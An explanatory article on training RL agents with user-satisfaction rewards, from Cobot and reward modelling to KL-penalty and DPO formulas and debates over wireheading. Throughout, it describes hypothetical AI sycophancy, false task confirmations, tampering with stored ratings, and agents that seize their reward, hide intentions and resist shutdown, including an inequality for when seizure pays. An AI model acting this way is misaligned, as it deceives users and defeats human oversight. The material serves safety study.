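# Using a user's own satisfaction as the reward for training reinforcement learning agents

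## How a user's satisfaction becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. In a video game, the reward is the game's own score. A program that answers questions or books flights has no built-in score, so some developers take one from its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart emoji or a rating out of five. A *user-satisfaction reward* is any training reward based on how satisfied the user reports or appears to be. Researchers disagree about what kind of agent this training produces, and much of the disagreement stems from how developers derive the reward.

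### Agents, policies and rewards

The *agent* is whatever learns and chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. Its *policy*, today usually a neural network, is the rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A policy can involve chance, such as choosing one action 80% of the time and another 20%. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials its policy shifts towards heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm, because those choices brought more reward.

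Training normally aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole task, so an action that scores badly now can still be right if it leads to better scores later. Language models are a partial exception because, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer usually make up the entire task, so nothing the user says or does later counts towards the score. Training that credits an action only with its immediate evaluation is *myopic*. This matters little for a thermostat, but it matters more when the rewards come from a person, because the answers can change that person.

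In the introductory chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call maximising reward the agent's "sole objective" and also call reward the primary basis for altering the policy. The first description treats reward as something the agent pursues, while the second treats it as a cause that changes the agent, which need not care about reward. An engineer tuning a thermostat can use the two descriptions interchangeably, but much of the dispute about training on human approval is over which one is true of the finished agent.

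In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must indicate what the designer wants done. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A chess program meets this condition because no move alters the rules. A user is also outside the agent, but the agent can influence how the user judges it by persuading them.

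Most language models have learned from paid *annotators*, who judge outputs under a company's written guidelines, rather than from users. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) object that annotators poorly represent real users, whose goals and circumstances vary far more than any guideline allows for. Annotators also don't share a fixed standard. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

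Users have an advantage over annotators in knowing what they asked for and why, but they are also more exposed to manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. A user, however, reveals opinions, moods and weak spots by talking to the model. With user feedback, the person who wrote the prompt also always judges the answers. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the same person should do both, given the danger of *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

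### From the work to the number

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight. Once the assistant has done some work, the user forms a possibly mistaken belief about that work. How satisfied they are depends on that belief, what they wanted, and their mood. They may then give a *satisfaction signal*, something observable that developers take as evidence of satisfaction. Software records the signal and turns it into a number, which is the agent's reward.

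Even when the assistant is honest, the reward is only loosely linked to the user's satisfaction. The possible signals Han and colleagues list include hearts, thumbs, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the heart, which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. A message counts as 1 if it has a heart and 0 if it doesn't, so a delighted user who presses nothing is recorded the same way as one who quits in disgust. Han and colleagues say that the heart is a practical proxy and that they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

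An agent can raise its reward at any point along the chain. It can do better work, such as finding a seat at the price and time the user asked for, which is what the reward is meant to encourage. It can also change what the user believes, such as by confirming a booking that does not exist. Williams and colleagues observe of a simulated version of this case that the user does not see the exchange between the assistant and the airline's system. The user may discover that there is no booking only at the airport, long after pressing thumbs-up.

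The agent can also raise the user's satisfaction without misleading them about the outcome. Flattery does this immediately. For example, a user may know the flight is wrong but forgive it because the conversation was so pleasant. Changing the user's tastes takes longer. If the assistant gradually persuades someone to stop caring about direct flights, they become easier to please, and their ratings will rise even though the bookings haven't changed. This kind of influence is hard to judge from outside, because a good human travel agent changes customers' minds too, and does them no wrong by introducing them to night trains.

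The agent can also influence how the user reports their satisfaction. If it asks for a rating just after a joke, or pleads that a low score will harm it, a dissatisfied user may press thumbs-up anyway. An agent with access to the computer that stores the scores can change the recorded score, or the program that computes it, regardless of what the user pressed.

When an agent influences the person giving feedback so that the feedback improves but the work does not, researchers call it *feedback tampering*. *Wireheading* is the broader term for obtaining reward by acting on whatever produces or records it, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Forging an entry in the reward record is a clear example. Charming the user also counts if the user is considered part of the system that produces the reward, a view that is hard to avoid when the reward is the user's satisfaction.

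Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make this kind of reasoning precise in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. They then draw a causal diagram with arrows running from the agent's actions to its rewards. If no path of arrows leads from an action through a given variable to the reward, the agent has nothing to gain by controlling that variable. If such a path exists, the agent may still have nothing to gain, because its influence might be too weak or the reward might already be as high as it can go.

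In the flight example, the user's beliefs, tastes and button presses all lie on such paths, and so does the log if the agent can reach it. The diagram therefore doesn't rule out the agent influencing any of these, but it doesn't show that the agent will. That depends on which routes the agent finds and how much reward each one yields. A thumbs-up obtained by lying gives the same reward of 1 as a thumbs-up for a good booking.

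### When the learning happens

Much of the theory concerns an agent that learns continuously from its user. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it is in use, though they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training done elsewhere. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version in which the user doesn't have to judge every action. The user's feedback trains a *reward model*, which predicts the signal the user would give, and the agent learns from those predictions. The reward model and the agent learn at the same time, while the user continues to give feedback. Such an agent could, in principle, try things out on one person and keep whatever works on them.

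Companies have mostly trained chatbots in batches. Han and colleagues used a million examples from logged conversations to train a reward model to predict heart reactions, then trained the chatbot for about 10,000 steps against that model and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same basic step, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one ChatGPT update, those signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

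No user is present while the policy trains against the reward model, so the policy cannot experiment on individual people. It learns from a summary of what has pleased many people, which includes any flattery that pleased them as well as the reward model's mistakes. If the company repeats the cycle, it uses ratings of each version to train the next, so users' reactions change the agent's behavior only when a new version is released.

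Users often talk to a model whose policy stays fixed until the next release. The system logs a thumbs-down without changing the model. The model can still adapt within a conversation, or use stored notes about earlier ones, but only in ways its training made possible. If such a chatbot flatters people, it does so because of how past rewards shaped its policy. It no longer receives rewards, so saying that it flatters people in order to be rewarded is imprecise at best.

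### How far the reward moves the policy

With nothing to hold it back, a policy that maximises reward perfectly would give only the highest-scoring answer, every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences exactly. Developers therefore start from a capable model and charge it for moving away. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. To compute it, take each answer the new policy gives, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average over the answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. Training then maximises

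expected reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most training from human feedback used a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) − reward/β. This quantity equals the KL divergence between the new policy and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z, which training cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity*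 (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general theorem and traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers on language models later largely rediscovered.

The flight booking example illustrates the formula with invented figures. The booking has failed, and the assistant can either say so or falsely confirm it. An honest report gets a thumbs-up 20% of the time and a false confirmation 90%, so their rewards are 0.2 and 0.9. Before training, the assistant gives the false confirmation in 1% of cases and the honest report in the rest. At β = 0.1, the honest report has a weight of 0.99 × exp(2), about 7.3, and the false confirmation has a weight of 0.01 × exp(9), about 81. The false confirmation has 92% of the total weight, so the formula raises its probability from 1% to 92%.

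| | False confirmations | Answers that earn a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 21% |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 23% |
| β = 0.2 | 25% | 38% |
| β = 0.1 | 92% | 84% |

The assistant books no flight in any of these rows, but a developer who watched only the right-hand column would think the product was steadily improving. The effect of training also rises sharply as β falls. Training multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by exp(0.7/β), which is about 4 at β = 0.5, 33 at β = 0.2 and nearly 1,100 at β = 0.1. The false confirmation becomes more likely than the truthful reply at a β of roughly 0.15.

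A strict penalty keeps the lie rare, but it also holds back improvements. If the 1% answer had instead offered a good alternative flight, with the same 90% approval, β = 0.5 would have held that to 4% as well. Retraining weakens the protection further. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and users keep reacting as before, the multipliers compound, so five rounds at β = 0.5 end at the same 92% as one round at β = 0.1. In practice, users might react differently, since people who have missed a flight become harder to reassure.

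The formula describes the result of ideal training. A real run may stop well short of that result, or may not produce the rewarded answer often enough for the assistant to learn it. The formula also gives only the probabilities of answers. An assistant that says "booked" to get the thumbs-up and one that says it out of habit can have exactly the same probabilities in this situation but behave quite differently in a new one.

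That gap leaves room for five views of what a user-satisfaction reward produces. Leike and colleagues build on the hope that feedback can teach an agent what its user intends, which would make the agent helpful. Others predict that a capable agent will come to want the reward itself and will seize the means of producing it when it can. Other researchers hold that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and so gives an agent habits but no particular interest in reward. Some worry most that the agent may learn to change a user's beliefs or tastes so that the user is easier to satisfy. And some would use satisfaction as evidence about what the user wants, without making it the thing the agent maximises. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how closely satisfaction follows real help, whether training instils an aim or a set of habits, whether it rewards an agent for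 the later effects of changing someone, and how many users are *gameable*, meaning that harmful means can bring them to give positive feedback. Treating satisfaction as evidence also raises the question of whether an agent that learns from ratings can be kept from manufacturing them.

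## The case for letting users set the reward

Supporters of user-satisfaction rewards argue first that users know better than annotators what they want help for. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a proof may want to pass an exam or to decide whether to study mathematics at all, and a good answer for one purpose can be a poor one for the other. They add that users judge help after trying it, and that user reactions are more plentiful than any labels a company could buy. New reactions also keep arriving, so developers can correct a mistaken reward.

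Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, focus mainly on when the judgement is made. They call an annotator's verdict "prejudgement" because it comes before the outcome, as when an annotator scores a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. This limits the agent to strategies that annotators can appreciate, since one they underrate gets a low score however well it would have worked. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty, which measures the recipe's actual result. Silver and Sutton call this a *grounded* reward because it arises from the agent's environment, which includes the user.

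The argument is strongest for experiences like taste and pain, which nobody can judge better than the user. It is weaker for a medicine whose side effects take ten years to appear, because a patient who reports next week is also judging before those effects are known.

### Cobot, an agent trained by a community

In 2000, a team based largely at AT&T Labs let users of LambdaMOO, an online community set in a text-based virtual world, train an agent directly. Users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the busy Living Room. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a word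 game in which users agree with a phrase.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot credited the feedback mainly to its latest action. Hugs and spanks also counted, but less. Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate policy, learned from that user's feedback alone, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present, so the most eager trainers couldn't decide how it treated everyone else. The earlier *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) mentions a private trial before the launch, which the team used partly to set how often Cobot spoke, because people in LambdaMOO had little patience for chatty programs.

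Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, from 254 users. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random. A few dedicated trainers got clear results. "User M" gave feedback 594 times and seemed to love roll calls, which Cobot's policy for that user chose with probability 0.99. "User S" preferred comments on the mood of the room, which the policy chose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these users' tastes when they came in and back when they left.

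Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning would mean the training had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a routine they enjoyed at first could later annoy them. The second is that people stopped giving feedback once Cobot did what they wanted. The records of Users M and S support the second explanation, since both rewarded and punished Cobot less often even though it had learned their preferences. The explanations are hard to separate for the community as a whole, because people also stop giving feedback when they are bored.

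If contented users stop responding, a reward of zero can mean that the agent is doing everything right. An agent that maximised its total reward would then earn more by giving people reasons to keep responding than by leaving them content. With only nine actions, Cobot had little opportunity to learn this strategy, but a chatbot has far more.

Cobot also changed its users' behaviour, although it wasn't trained to. It answered questions about who interacted with whom, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that people began competing to rise on its list of favourite "playmates" or to be the "most hugged". Some of the social consequences were severe enough that the team added controls.

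### Learning what the user would have said

Cobot learned only from feedback that people gave it. The reward model that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 needs less feedback from the user because it predicts the rest. The agent can then practise for far longer than any user would watch. The user also doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions produced a good outcome, because the agent has to work that out.

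Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback. They find this reasonable because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning systems can already learn concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, just as a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook it. If so, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

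Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward exists. They take the set of all possible records of an agent's actions and observations in which it behaves as the user would want. If this set isn't empty, one suitable reward function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its record so far is in the set. Any policy that is optimal for this reward behaves as the user would want with probability 1. The proof doesn't show that a reward model could learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback, which they treat as an open question.

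They are less hopeful about raw numerical rewards. They note that people generally train agents poorly this way because their rewards often depend on the agent's current policy. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt and later ignore the same behaviour from an agent that has improved. Some of Cobot's trainers seem to have done something similar.

Some outcomes are too long or too technical for a user to judge without help. For these, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate a more capable agent. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. It is unknown whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one level to the next.

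Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment that shows why feedback should continue. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed, because it had found ways of playing that the model wrongly rated highly. Leike and colleagues list continued feedback during training as one remedy. A user who sees the agent exploiting a loophole can give that behavior a low rating, and the reward model can then learn to do the same.

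This is the most concrete reason to think an adaptive reward can correct itself, but it applies only to errors in the reward model. Leike and colleagues treat interference with the feedback as a separate problem, which may require protecting the feedback instead of making the model more accurate. If an agent has convinced its user that a failed booking succeeded, more ratings from that user will train the reward model to score false confirmations highly.

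### Learning from what users say next

Companies adopted reward models but mostly relied on annotators for the judgements. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose learning from users again, but from their words instead of their ratings. They argue that annotators judge isolated prompts outside any real conversation, and that collecting more labels requires a larger budget.

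Users often give feedback unprompted. When a language model sorted the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, it classed only 1.25% of user messages as praise, but 26.5% as repeating a request with a correction, complaint or clarification. After the fifth turn of a conversation, such repeated requests made up 83% of user messages. Corrections are thus far more common than the heart reactions that Meta trained on. Users' tastes also differed. In a sample of 5,000 users, half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a guideline favouring either would disappoint many people.

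Jin and colleagues turn these conversations into training data in two ways. In *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises an answer that the user complained about. If someone replies that they wanted statistics, the model adds them, and the new answer counts as better than the old one in training. *User-based rewards* cover requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one using a "persona", a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair.

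Both methods train the policy through *direct preference optimisation*, which learns from pairs of answers. Its objective follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + β × log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Training therefore needs only the policy's own probabilities. It maximises the average of

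log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old) for the better answer − log(new ÷ old) for the worse answer]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts a difference in reward into the probability that someone would prefer the first answer. The objective rises as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Jin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers to the same users. OpenAI's o3 judged the comparisons. The table gives the percentage each version won when it could consult the user's persona.

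| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| User-based rewards | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |

A generic reward model, which used no information about the individual user, raised the overall score by 17 points. Learning from personas or complaints added another 4 to 6.5 points, mainly by improving personalisation. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama model in 73–74% of comparisons, although they were judging on behalf of other people.

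The raw feedback was of little use until Jin and colleagues filtered it. Some users made harmful requests or contradicted what they had asked for earlier. User-guided rewrites improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points without filtering, but by 23.4 points after reward models removed the poor examples.

Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics, using simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong without giving the right answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users' complaints were based on human annotations of errors, so the result shows the value of accurate criticism, which real users may not be able to give.

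All this training used a fixed set of old conversations. Jin and colleagues believe a deployed model would improve much more if it kept learning from its users, but they did not test this. Unlike theirs, such a model could also learn what works on the people it talks to.

### Measurements tuned by satisfaction

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years. They propose using the user's satisfaction to adjust a second reward, which the agent would pursue from day to day. Satisfaction would not itself be the reward for each action.

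Suppose a user tells the agent, "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and selects measurements that suit the goal, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. It combines them into a single number, the reward. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number, even if some of its advice brings no immediate benefit. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust how the network selects and weighs the measurements. If the user is exhausted because the agent has pushed up the step count at the expense of rest, the network can learn to give sleep more weight. For someone learning Spanish, the reward might start as exam results.

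Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*. If the network's adjustable settings are θ, the structure is roughly:

- **Lower level:** find the policy π(θ) that earns the most reward as computed from the measurements under θ.
- **Upper level:** choose the θ for which π(θ) leads to the best feedback from the user.

The measurements supply a reward even when the user is silent, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning. That would help with the problem Cobot's trainers posed. Flattery also distorts the measurements less than it distorts a rating, because complimenting a user doesn't improve their score in a Spanish exam.

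The proposal's main safety argument is that people could fix a bad reward before it did much harm. Silver and Sutton use the familiar example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. They say signs of human concern could change its reward long before it consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them, and say that in both cases there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

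The correction works if users notice the problem in time and report it honestly. Users will probably report sore knees caused by a fitness agent. But if the agent slowly damages a user's heart while making them feel wonderful, the user may not report it unless one of the measurements happens to reveal the damage.

The upper level also brings back the problem the measurements were meant to avoid. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the user's feedback can be viewed as the agent's single overall objective, with the measurements as a means of maximising it. On that view, a system that found students were happier with an easy exam could learn to reward itself for results on easy exams. Long-term training would also give an agent credit for the later effects of influencing its user, which myopic training does not. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that an agent built this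 way would come to pursue the reward itself.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

A similar dispute began two decades earlier, when Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed using human happiness to control machines far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws because they are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. Hibbard wanted to give machines something like love instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more powerful machines, so that people's happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it.

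Hibbard did foresee that a machine maximising average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore argued that it should value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and predict people's future happiness as well as respond to their present expressions of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of superintelligent AI, raised a different worry in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether the recogniser would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, since these would be much easier to produce than happy people. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message, he added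 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them should count. Suppose the training data has human smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. The rule "human smiles" fits the data perfectly, but so does "human smiles and molecular smiley faces", because the data contains no molecular smiley faces. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. A superintelligence could see exactly how a drawing differs from a face and still be rewarded for both.

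Hibbard's reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that a machine could mistake drawings for people, but it doesn't show that a recogniser will classify things as its designers would. High accuracy on familiar faces gives limited reassurance, because a powerful machine can create things that nobody thought to include in the examples. The frozen reward model in the Atari experiment failed in this way on a small scale.

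Hibbard had already revised the plan in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning. One process would learn what human happiness looks like, with people confirming or rejecting its judgements, while another would learn how to produce that happiness. This resembles Silver and Sutton's two levels, and it addresses the problem of the smiley faces, since people could say that a drawing is not a happy person. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could manufacture things that resembled people by its own standards and that said yes to whatever was easiest to make.

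Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the recogniser is perfect. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could surgically fix their faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a 2003 exchange, using an imaginary drug called "euphoride". In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would care about long-term happiness, and would learn that this comes from things like family, freedom and friends and that drug addiction destroys it. He wrote that he took pleasure in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and never considered drugging her to hear it. But a husband presumably cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and the dispute was about whether the machine would come to care about people beyond their signs of happiness.

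By 2008 Hibbard had made the target "long-term life satisfaction", which would rule out a brief high followed by misery. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that this was not enough, because the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Someone altered to want very little might be truly satisfied for life, and a perfect recogniser would correctly classify them as satisfied. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, and called it "moot" given what he considered the true error. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem earlier.

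Hibbard's reply about accuracy therefore answers only the smiley-face objection. It does not address the error he later conceded, in which the machine recognises satisfaction correctly but changes people to make them easier to satisfy. Continued feedback has the same limit. It can correct a reward that counts the wrong things, as long as people notice and object, but people changed in this way will have no complaint.

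## The view that the agent will come to want the reward itself

Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, whom Hibbard credited with describing the general problem, were worried about agents that choose actions for the reward they bring, rather than about machines misreading faces. Such an agent will help its user only while helping is the best way to get reward. If it finds a surer way, such as taking control of whatever delivers the reward, it no longer has a reason to satisfy the user. People who hold this view expect a capable agent to look for such a way, and to serve its user well until it finds one. An agent "wants" reward in this sense if it compares plans by how much reward it expects from each, whether or not it has feelings.

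### Why a planner would secure its reward

AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines the agent's task as maximising the sum of its future rewards, without specifying what the rewards are for.

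According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI discussed the possibility that an advanced AI rewarded by people would manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and again raises the possibility that it might threaten its teacher, but adds that the answers to many questions about such a robot probably depend on its upbringing. Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents may alter their environment in any way that raises the reward, whether or not this achieves what people wanted. Hibbard illustrates the danger with an agent that earns reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the rewards continue without the help.

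Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a reinforcement learning agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own inputs, including its reward, before they reach it. The agent uses the box. The wiki article *Delusion Box* explains that such an agent's goal depends only on its inputs, so effects on the outside world don't count against using the box. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose program the environment can change. They found that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the main remaining threat is damage to the agent.

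*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that controls its own reward. Such an agent can have the maximum reward at every moment, even when it could not have satisfied any human request. To keep receiving it, the agent has to survive, which takes electricity and spare parts and may mean controlling much of the economy. Until it has that control, it may do its ordinary work only to avoid suspicion.

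An invented example shows when seizing the reward pays. Suppose an assistant earns an average reward of *u* per task, where the maximum is 1, and expects *T* more tasks. Trying to seize its reward channel would take the time of *k* tasks, during which it earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, after which it gets 1 every time. If the attempt fails, its developers shut it down and it gets nothing. Seizure has the higher expected reward when

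*p* × (*T* − *k*) > *u* × *T*.

Let *u* be 0.8 and *k* be 20. With 100 tasks left, even an attempt that was certain to succeed would only match honest work. With 1,000 left, the attempt does better than honest work if its chance of success exceeds about 82%, and with a million left the threshold is barely above 80%. Seizure therefore becomes more attractive as the number of remaining tasks grows, and less attractive as the reward for honest work rises. An agent that expects to grow more capable can also wait for its chances to improve.

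One reply is to change how the agent judges its plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a box inside the agent that works out what rewards people would want to give. If the agent aims for a high output from the box, it has a reason to tamper with the box. If it instead uses the current box to score the predicted results of each plan, a plan to tamper with the box will get a low score. This removes the incentive to tamper with the box, but someone still has to teach the box what people want, and an agent could gain by manipulating the teacher.

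### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

AIXI maximises reward by definition, so its behaviour can't show that a real agent would do the same. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to show this from assumptions about any sufficiently advanced agent. Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

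The argument begins with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and software passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the goal is correct, but the agent's experience fits two explanations of where its reward comes from. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera reads. The two numbers have always matched, so past data can't show which model is right.

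Cohen also describes a person who enters how satisfied they are into a computer. In the distal model, reward comes from the person's satisfaction, while in the proximal model it can come from the number stored in the computer. An agent convinced of the distal model would have some reason for restraint because, as Cohen notes, the person might not be satisfied if it took over the world on their behalf.

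The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen and his co-authors first assume that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, and has to work out early in each game what earns points if it is to do well. The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will run a test when the information is worth more than what it gives up to get it. The third is that it doesn't start out overwhelmingly biased towards the distal model, and the fourth is that it gives up little by testing the two models.

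With the magic box, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. With the satisfied user, it could change one of the user's stored ratings. The reward then matches the number on the paper or the altered rating, which rules out the distal model, so the agent plans with the proximal model from then on.

The last two assumptions are that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to gain lasting control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible. If the agent only edited the stored number, people would notice and switch it off, so it also needs to prevent them from interfering.

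The agent would also never stop trying to secure its reward. Cohen says it would still act to raise its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for instance by building defences against comets. The University of Oxford's summary of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Its defences would use energy that people also need, including to grow food.

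Cohen's interviewers suggested teaching the agent that tampering doesn't count. Developers could cover the camera a few times during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answered that the new data would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with his example of molecular smiley faces. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might still make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and would like researchers to investigate this.

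### Which assumptions are open to doubt

Cohen names exceptions to several of the assumptions. A chess program would probably never consider the proximal model, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory involving Earth, a computer and a simulated board. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that does not seek out information in the assumed way. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids drastic new actions.

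An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would also have to use a large share of them on an experiment, and one that cares only about the next hour would have little time to take over anything. Cohen cautions that such an agent might break the clock that ends the hour. He suggests sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and having it value only rewards received before the door opens. It might still deceive that person, but it would gain nothing from events outside after the person leaves. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) analyses an agent that counts only the rewards in its current episode. The paper proves that, for any fixed margin, the agent's expected reward will fall short of what a human's policy would earn by that margin only finitely many times. The drawback of sealing the room is that all the agent's useful work has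 to pass through one person's understanding.

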